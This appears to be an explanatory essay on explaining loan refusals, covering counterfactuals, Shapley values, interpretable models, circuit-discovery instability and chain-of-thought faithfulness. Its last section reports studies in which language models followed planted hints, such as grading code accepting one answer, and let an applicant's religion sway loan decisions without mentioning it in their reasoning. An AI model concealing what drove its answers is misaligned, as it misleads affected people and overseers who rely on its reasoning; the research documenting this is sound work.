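Lang's anchor leaves out her late payment, which accounted for more than a quarter of the gap in the Shapley table. Both explanations are correct. The late payment lowered her score, but with her income and debts, the lender would have refused her even without it. If the lender sent her only the Shapley values, she might spend months trying to get the late payment off her record and still not get the loan.

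Ribeiro and colleagues also computed anchors for a model of 400 decision trees trained on loans from the Lending Club website. A credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor included being male and Black, and the researchers concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. In a user study the researchers ran on their own method, people shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people shown linear explanations or no explanation.

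### Who can check which explanation

An engineer at the lender can check all of these explanations, since she has the model and the data. The auditor and Lang depend on what the lender gives them.

| Explanation | What it takes to compute | What an auditor who can run the model could check | What Lang could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | Nothing further | Whether it reproduces the lender's decisions | The whole sum, if the lender publishes the formula |
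| Counterfactual | Many runs of the model, and the spread of each feature among applicants | Whether an income just above €66,000 gets the loan (one run), and whether a smaller change would do (many runs) | Whether the change is realistic for her |
| LIME | Thousands of runs, and a definition of "nearby" | How far the linear model departs from the real one | Whether the directions make sense, such as more income helping |
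| Shapley values | Runs on mixtures of Lang and the comparison applicants, and data on those applicants | Whether the contributions follow from the stated comparison | Whether they add up to the stated gap |
| Anchor | Many runs, and a definition of "nearby" | How often the rule holds | Whether she fits the rule |

Lang's checks on the post-hoc explanations are weak because a false explanation could pass them all. For example, a lender could invent three contributions that add up to −1.5. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that a lender and a rejected applicant have opposing interests, so the lender may shape the explanation to suit its own. Even an accurate explanation may not show that the refusal was wrong.

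### The case for using only models people can read

One option is to require lenders to use a formula, since it is so much easier to check. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a similar argument. It argues that where decisions seriously affect people's lives, organisations should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

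Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can't be perfectly faithful. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the lender could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether their own case is one of them.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have used those without using race itself.

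This argument works well against explanations that stand in for the model, as LIME's linear model does, but less well against counterfactuals. "You would have got the loan on an income of €67,000" can be exactly true of a model without being a substitute for it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. The most useful counterfactual is the one easiest for the applicant to act on, but the lender doesn't know whether Lang would find it easier to earn more or to pay off debt, and Lang may not know until she tries.

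She also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which makes data-entry errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of inputs, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. Lang can check three inputs in a minute but would struggle to check 130.

All this would matter less if readable models predicted much worse. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and debt. Her example is a machine-learned model that predicts rearrest using three short rules about age, sex and number of past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from a longer, secret formula, but it doesn't test the simple rules against the best complex models. Rudin herself says that COMPAS is not a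 machine learning model and would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

Rudin's credit example is closer to Lang's case. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that the interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes, and an interpretable model she had helped build won one of the prizes.

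She also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a dataset allows many different models that predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. That is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular dataset, and finding one can be computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that this work takes substantial resources, but argues that a flawed model in a high-stakes setting is worse.

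### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Inventors of post-hoc methods assume the opposite. Lundberg and Lee wrote that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that interpretable rules are unsuitable for most work with text or images and are sometimes not accurate enough for other work.

In credit scoring, researchers usually compare models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, in which methods that combine many models consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

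The gap has since grown. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best was TabPFN-3, a large network that its developers trained in advance on other tables, most of them synthetic. It takes a lender's past loans as input instead of training on them. In an experiment on six of the larger datasets, with the share of defaults set at 15%, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783, CatBoost (which combines many decision trees) 0.770, and logistic regression 0.716. Logistic regression therefore put about 67 fewer pairs per 1,000 in the right order than TabPFN-3 did.

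When the researchers reduced defaults to 0.25% of loans, logistic regression slightly outperformed CatBoost, though not TabPFN-3. Its predicted default rate was also almost exactly right on average, while TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. This underestimate would matter to a lender with a fixed threshold like Lang's, although lenders can correct for it afterwards.

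But logistic regression is only one readable model, and comparing it with the best black box exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) included better readable models in its comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on four collections of datasets.

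| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

An explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model like the one in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study, was within two points of CatBoost on every collection and slightly ahead on one. TabICLv2, the same kind of model as TabPFN-3, beat it by 1.4 to 5.1 points. These results come from general collections with at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so they are only a rough guide for a lender with millions of past loans.

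TICL³, built by Eisenberg and colleagues, comes within 1.6 points of TabICLv2. For each applicant, it uses TabICLv2 to find similar past cases and fits a linear formula, which makes the prediction. Lang could redo the calculation, but the next applicant would get a different formula, and nobody could tell why TICL³ had picked an applicant's past cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected the prediction by influencing which cases were picked. I would therefore hesitate to count TICL³ as inherently interpretable for an outsider, even though its explanation is the actual calculation of the score.

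Lenders can also make a complex model partly predictable by requiring, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repayment. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) found that such constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9% on five public credit datasets, and typically by less than 0.2% on large datasets. Lang still couldn't read the model, but she would know that a raise couldn't count against her.

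Rudin was right that nobody should assume a large trade-off between accuracy and readability, but in credit scoring, readable models do now seem to be somewhat less accurate. Some of the harm falls on applicants, since a lender with a less accurate model will refuse more people who would have repaid. The size of the accuracy gap depends on the lender's data and on how hard it has tried to build a good readable model.

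Lenders have little reason to try building an interpretable model. The finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable, and ranked both above whether anyone could understand the model. Rudin proposed banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A lender could escape that rule if its black box were even slightly more accurate. Her weaker proposal, which would still apply, is that organisations using a black box must report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The lender would then have to build an interpretable model and measure its accuracy.

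## Would a second analyst reach the same explanation?

Two analysts who use different methods or settings may produce different explanations of the same complex model. An auditor has no readable formula to compare these explanations with, so she has to test their faithfulness indirectly. Researchers have devised many tests for this, and different tests can rank the same two explanations differently.

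### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Suppose Lang's European lender replaces its formula with a model whose scores depend on combinations of features. A typical approved applicant scores 2.5, and the lender still refuses anyone who scores zero or below. Compared with that applicant, Lang loses 2 points for her lower income and another 3 for having both high debts and a late payment, although neither alone would lower her score. Her score is 2.5 − 2 − 3 = −2.5. The lender's letter has room for one reason, and the lender is deciding between her income and her late payment.

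Most tests change the inputs and measure how the model responds:

- *Removing the reason.* The auditor replaces the named feature with the approved applicant's value, and the score should change a lot. Replacing Lang's income raises her score by 2 points and replacing her late payment raises it by 3, so the late payment is the better reason.
- *Keeping only the reason.* The auditor replaces every other feature, and the score should stay close to −2.5. With only her low income left, Lang scores 0.5. With only the late payment left, she scores 2.5, as if nothing were wrong. Income is now the better reason.
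- *Predicting the output.* This test needs an explanation with a number for each feature. Shapley values assign 2 points to income and 1.5 each to debt and the late payment. They correctly predict that replacing all three features raises the score by 5, but they predict a rise of 1.5 for the late payment alone, when the real figure is 3. The numbers 2, 3 and 3 would predict every single change correctly and get the total wrong.

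This is a smaller version of an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). A lender that ranks reasons by Shapley value would name Lang's income. But raising her income to the approved applicant's level would leave her at −0.5, still refused, while removing the late payment would get her the loan.

Shanklin and colleagues also built a model with four yes-or-no features, along with three explanations of one of its outputs. Each of the three tests ranked a different explanation first. Because the model was invented, this result shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't indicate how common they are.

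They argue that none of the tests is the correct one, because a list of reasons can mean that the decision depended on these features or that these features were enough to produce it. The lender has to decide which of these it is claiming in its letter, and the purpose of the letter can help. For example, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved one, and illustrated this with someone well above the average. Shanklin and colleagues think someone who only just qualified would be a better comparison, since the letter should show applicants where they fell short. They found arguments on both sides about joint effects like Lang's and left that question open. A lender can therefore still choose whichever test supports its explanation, unless it has to name the test before it sees the results.

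Other tests alter the model. An analyst can scramble the weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Another test, ROAR, removes the features that an explanation marks as important, retrains the model without them and measures how much accuracy drops. Retraining avoids a weakness of the input tests, which can create applicants unlike any the model has seen. But the retrained model is a different model and may use other features instead. If people with high debts usually also have late payments, it may use late payments in place of debt and lose little accuracy, even though the original model relied on debt.

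### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

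The interviewees didn't mind if the raw numbers differed, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on each of these for six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about rearrest, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset, which has twenty features to COMPAS's seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

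Some disagreements between explanations are harmless. Lang's anchor left out her late payment and her Shapley values included it, but both were right because they answered different questions. An applicant still needs to know which question her explanation answers, and the people who choose the method often have no principled way to do so. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

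### Looking inside the model

One possible way to settle these disagreements is to examine the calculation itself. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that early work often looked for individual units that responded to recognisable things. But networks can spread a concept over many units, so researchers began to look for patterns across units and for circuits, which describe how several parts work together.

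A common test case is a sentence such as "After Petra and Tom left the bank, Tom handed the letter to", which a language model should complete with "Petra". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. To find the circuit responsible, an analyst typically does the following:

1. Write a second sentence with a different answer, such as "After Petra and Tom left the bank, Petra handed the letter to".
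2. Run the network on both sentences and record what each internal part outputs.
3. Run the second sentence again, but overwrite one part's output with the value recorded for the first sentence, and measure how far the answer moves from "Tom" back towards "Petra".
4. Repeat this for every part or connection and for many pairs of sentences, average the results, and keep the connections with the largest effects.

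The analyst then tests the circuit by running the first sentence while holding every connection outside the circuit at the value it has for the second sentence. Suppose switching from the second sentence to the first raises the full network's preference for "Petra" over "Tom" by 5 points, and raises the circuit's by 4. The circuit's faithfulness is then 4/5, or 0.8, by the definition in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026).

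Overwriting connections one at a time is slow, so most analysts estimate the effects with a faster approximation. They also must choose how to write the second sentence, what value to overwrite with, how to score the answer, and how many connections to keep. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how analysts disable the rest of the network.

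### One behaviour can have many explanations

Better measurement would solve the problem if each behaviour had only one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether it does on networks small enough to search completely. They trained one network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could, for example, check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

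The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't lead to a single explanation either. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly.

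Widening a network's hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so networks with less spare capacity may have fewer interpretations. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a network computing XOR is very different from a language model. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuit-like subnetworks of a language model that both perform the name task perfectly and share only 4.1% of their connections.

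### How often would two analysts file different statements?

European law requires suppliers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, and a circuit could form part of it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured whether two competent analysts, given the same model and software, would write compatible statements for that documentation. Because the model is fixed, none of the variation between statements comes from equally good models making different decisions.

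The model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the scoring metric, the values that replace disabled connections, and the wording of the sentences. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main experiment. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the required standard in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced a statement.

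A fixed program, not a person, turned each circuit into a statement about which layers of the network contributed most (early, middle or late) and how many parts were involved (sparse, moderate or distributed). There were nine possible statements.

The *flip rate* is the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of combinations, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts study the network of Lang's lender. Five conclude it refuses people mainly because of debt, three say income and two say late payments. Then F = 1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1)/(10×9) = 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. If Lang's lender hired one of these analysts and an auditor hired another, the two analysts would probably disagree.

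Under Mahale's filing rule, a supplier may file the most common statement only if at least a share 1 − α of the combinations lead to it, where α is the disagreement that the authority will tolerate. With α = 20%, at least eight of the ten analysts must agree, so the lender's five are not enough. Even this rule is fairly lenient, because if eight analysts said debt and two said income, the lender could file although two analysts picked at random would disagree 36% of the time.

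In the experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, far below the 80% required by the loosest standard Mahale considered. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", had a share of 28.5%. Mahale also tried a simpler statement meant for affected persons, with only two possible versions, and pairs still differed 39.5% of the time.

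Mahale then checked whether fixing some of the choices would solve the problem.

| What stays the same | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The values that replace disabled connections | 70.1% |
| The scoring metric | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| The size of the circuit, with connections picked at random | 42.3% |

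The circuits found by the search yield more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size, so the search does find something. Still, the lowest figure exceeds the 20% that Mahale set in advance as the threshold for instability.

The 27% is also an average over very different cases. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits that large, because they touch every part of the network, so an auditor can learn nothing from their agreement. At every size from 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

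However, some of Mahale's settings are hard to defend. A third of the combinations that produced a statement gave circuits with only ten of the network's 32,491 connections. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did little better than guessing between the two names, and a careful analyst would probably discard them. More than half of the statements also came from one of the four scoring metrics, because most circuits failed the other three. The 73.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often careful analysts would disagree, although the flip rates for middle-sized circuits suggest that they would disagree often.

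*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises the main objection to this kind of study. It found that circuits made of different parts can carry out the same computation, so different statements might describe one mechanism. Mahale replies that the circuits in the experiment didn't behave alike. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of sentences, roughly the 61% expected by chance for two unrelated circuits that each get 73% right. This answers the objection for these circuits, though some of the mismatch must come from circuits that barely worked.

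The experiment covers one small model and one task. Mahale says the flip rate could be higher or lower in larger models, which have more parts. Mahale had registered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Larger models

Studies of larger models have been narrower. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated circuit searches on resampled data. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 56% across models and tasks, and circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, varied more than those in GPT-2 small. Changing two settings once produced a circuit that overlapped only 8.6% with the typical one. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average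 overlap exceeds 80%. They also warn that unstable results don't prove that several circuits are equally good, because some of the variation may be noise that more data or better methods could reduce.

Wu and colleagues reduced some of this variation with an improved scoring method, which found circuits at least as consistent across samples as the standard method's, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But when they rephrased a task, the smaller models they examined used different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the type of sentence. Better scoring can't fix this problem, because an analyst who studied one type of sentence would describe the network correctly for that type but be wrong about the other.

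Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives within a single group of neurons. The questions needed two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz picked twelve neurons that could switch a model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba" and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Alternatives were less common when the model was confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "confident" after seeing some of the results.

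Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks and still explain very little. Switching off twelve neurons in a smaller model lowered its confidence in its answers to questions about capital cities by 27%, while switching off random neurons did nothing. The model needed the twelve neurons to be on, but Yavuz found no sign that they held information about any particular city. Their values hardly changed from one question to the next, and swapping in the values from a different question had almost no effect.

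### Making the research auditable

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare directly.

One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, criticisms and partial results that don't fit in a paper. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on a scrambled network or trying several kinds of altered sentences. Software would also track which claims depend on which evidence. If someone refuted an assumption, the software would flag every claim that relied on it.

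One objection is that practical success should be enough, so an engineer who can steer a model doesn't need a committee's judgment. Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define success and check that the test resembles real use. To answer a second objection, that standards could stifle a young field, they want the guidelines to be minimal and easy to revise. The platform has no users yet, and they acknowledge that checking the largest models exhaustively may cost too much.

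Guidelines could rule out bad settings, such as those that produce ten-connection circuits. Mahale's flip rate could then measure how much disagreement remains. But a public platform works only if researchers can inspect the same model, which a lender may not allow.

### Useful to an engineer, unfit to file

An engineer can benefit from a circuit even if there are 84 others like it. Suppose the lender's network counts some late payments twice. The engineer finds a circuit that seems to cause this, switches it off, and checks whether the double counting stops. If it does, she has fixed the bug, and it doesn't matter that a colleague might have fixed it through different connections. If it doesn't, she tries again. In their paper on XOR, Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model.

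Someone who reads a filed statement can't do this. If the lender files "refusals depend mainly on the part of the network that handles debt", and another analyst would have written "late payments" instead of "debt", the auditor doesn't know which to believe. Worse, the lender could run many analyses and file the one that makes it look best. Mahale's rule would make this harder by requiring the lender to declare all defensible settings and report how many of them support its statement.

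The rule can count two analysts as disagreeing when both are right. A network may have two routes to the same answer, one through its early layers and one through its late ones. If each analyst finds a different route, both should be filed. Agreement also doesn't make a statement true. A regulator could bring the flip rate down to zero by requiring everyone to use the same software with the same settings, but every analyst would then make the same mistakes.

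Claims about what the model does are easier to reproduce. If the lender says that its original formula would have approved Lang on an income of €67,000, with everything else unchanged, any analyst who can run that formula will get the same answer.

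## Does a language model's own account of its reasoning count as an explanation?

Suppose Lang's European lender switches to a language model, which reads her whole application and writes text one word or part of a word at a time. It might write that her debts equal half her income, that she has a late payment and that her income is modest, and then refuse the loan. Lang can read this without any training, and nobody needs a separate method such as LIME to produce it. The text seems to meet the outsider's criterion, provided it describes what actually led to the refusal.

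### Reasoning before the answer and reasons afterwards

Current language models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. OpenAI says that its models use it to break down a request and consider several approaches, and that it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Each new word depends on the text so far, so a sum that the model works out early on can affect its answer.

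Lang could also ask the model afterwards why it refused her. This reply can't have influenced the decision, because the refusal is already in the model's input when it writes the reply. It is a post-hoc explanation that the model itself produces. A model's general statements about how it decides can also be wrong. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models wrote that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but slightly favoured women when choosing between applicants.

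Reasoning written before the answer is a better candidate for the explanation, but it can still leave things out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out that even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the text need not contain everything the model uses. The model can still draw on Lang's application when it writes the decision, so a detail in the application can affect the outcome without appearing in the reasoning.

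### Planting a hint

Researchers test for such omissions much as they test other explanations, by changing an input. Suppose the lender runs Lang's application twice, adding a note the second time from a loan officer who would refuse her. If the model approves the loan without the note and refuses it with the note, the note probably changed the decision. If the model's reasoning for the refusal mentions only her debts, it has left out the note.

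In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test like this on exam questions. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that later repeated the study, lists the six kinds of hint:

- The user remarks that they think the answer is, say, B.
- An earlier reply attributed to the model gives B as the answer.
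- A black square marks the answer in ten worked examples, and marks B in the real question.
- Data attached to the question includes an answer key that gives B.
- The prompt includes grading code that accepts only B.
- The prompt tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to a system and that the answer is B.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long and careful text is not evidence that the reasoning is complete.

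Planted hints are artificial, and a model might explain its reasoning more faithfully on ordinary requests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested ordinary questions without hints and still found unfaithful reasoning. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and justifying it differently each time. For example, it might agree that Lang is a safer borrower than her neighbour, and then agree that the neighbour is safer than Lang. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely.

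### Newer models and a problem with the judges

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time on average, and between 39.7% and 89.9% for individual models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the figure from 2025. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the two studies judged acknowledgment differently.

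The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how researchers judge it. Young's main figures come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which classified each text by whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave an average acknowledgment rate of 82.6%. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, the two methods gave rates of 53.9% and 97.3% respectively. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked seventh of the 12 by the first method and first by the second. The ranking of models is therefore unreliable, though by both methods every model failed to acknowledge some hints.

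An example from Redwood Research shows why judges disagree about whether a model's reasoning is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 received a question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, along with grading code that accepted only option B. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal, which was option C, and noted that it shouldn't rely on the code. It then answered B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. The answer cited her age and isolation but didn't mention the code, so anyone who saw only the answer would have found a plausible case for a guardian. One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted the reasoning as faithful because it discussed the code before the switch to B, while another, Claude 3 Opus, counted it as unfaithful because it argued against using the code.

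Redwood Research tested thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to be useful. Redwood Research found that every Claude model it tested still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, for these models and the newest Claude models, Redwood Research could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions. AI agents ran the experiments, and the human in charge was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

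### When the influence is somewhere in the file

A lender's model is more likely to come across a hint in an email or an old note while looking up an applicant's file, and would rarely see one as blunt as an answer key. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights on questions where the user's preferences might sway the answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a search tool. Some of these texts stated it outright, and others, such as email chains, only implied it.

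The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. They then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without such a record:

unrecorded = followed × (1 − recorded)

If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions this in 60% of those cases, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow it without mentioning it. Such unmentioned influence was more common for documents than for messages in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Asking the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four, so a lender can't rely on an instruction to fix the problem.

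Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps a reader detect tailored answers. They had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and score how tailored each answer was. With the reasoning, it scored a tailored answer above an untailored one about 72% of the time. Without the reasoning, it did at most two percentage points worse, and for preferences in documents the reasoning made no detectable difference. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three percentage points from the reasoning in every condition.

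### Loan decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loan decisions, using 2,500 invented applications. A language model suggested characteristics that might matter, such as the applicant's religion, and wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of them. The researchers looked for characteristics that consistently shifted decisions in one direction but appeared in the models' reasoning for no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

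In one pair of applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The reasoning for the refusal treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the reasoning for the approval, the same ratio was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither text mentioned religion. Across all applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points, and their reasoning mostly didn't cite gender.

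An applicant who read the refusal could check the debt ratio, find it correct, and still not know that religion had affected the decision. Knowing her own finances could help her spot a late payment recorded by mistake, but it wouldn't reveal the influence of religion.

These effects are small, the models date from 2025, and the paired applications may sometimes have differed in more than the intended characteristic. The reasoning also often mentions the factors that matter. In the other six models, it mentioned religion too often for religion to count as omitted. But the researchers counted a characteristic as mentioned even when the reasoning dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described demographic details in loan applications as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and an applicant can't tell from such a remark whether it is true.

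### Who gets to read the reasoning

All this assumes that someone can see the reasoning text. A lender would probably rent a model from an AI company, and the largest companies don't provide the full reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's guide for developers. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to return the full text unless the customer opts out.

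| Models | What the lender receives by default | What it can request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 5 and later | No reasoning text | A summary by a different model |
| OpenAI's hosted models, including GPT-6.2 | No reasoning text | A summary, for models that support it |
| Google's Gemini models, up to 3.8 | No reasoning text | A summary |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, through a host that follows its advice | The full reasoning | The answer without the reasoning |

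Anthropic says it shows only summaries of its models' reasoning to prevent misuse. Its newest models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. The company sends customers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back so that the model can continue where it left off. The lender could therefore have the full reasoning behind the decision to refuse Lang in its files but be unable to read it.

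Even if a summary of a model's reasoning is accurate, an auditor still has to check whether it matches the reasoning and whether the reasoning reflects what produced the decision. She can't check the first without the full text of the reasoning.

The lender may send Lang only the model's final answer, which is less likely than the reasoning text to mention what influenced the model. Young found keywords related to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, and the instructions asked the models to pick an option, not to list what had influenced them. But a lender that asks only for a decision and a short justification could easily get answers that leave out influences in the same way.

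### What the text is good for

Written reasoning is still valuable because it often contains information that nobody would otherwise have, and it is cheap to search. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge all 10,276 cases, about half a cent each. At that price, a lender or an auditor with access to the text could search every refusal for mentions of neighbourhood. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can be informative enough for monitoring even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's internal calculation.

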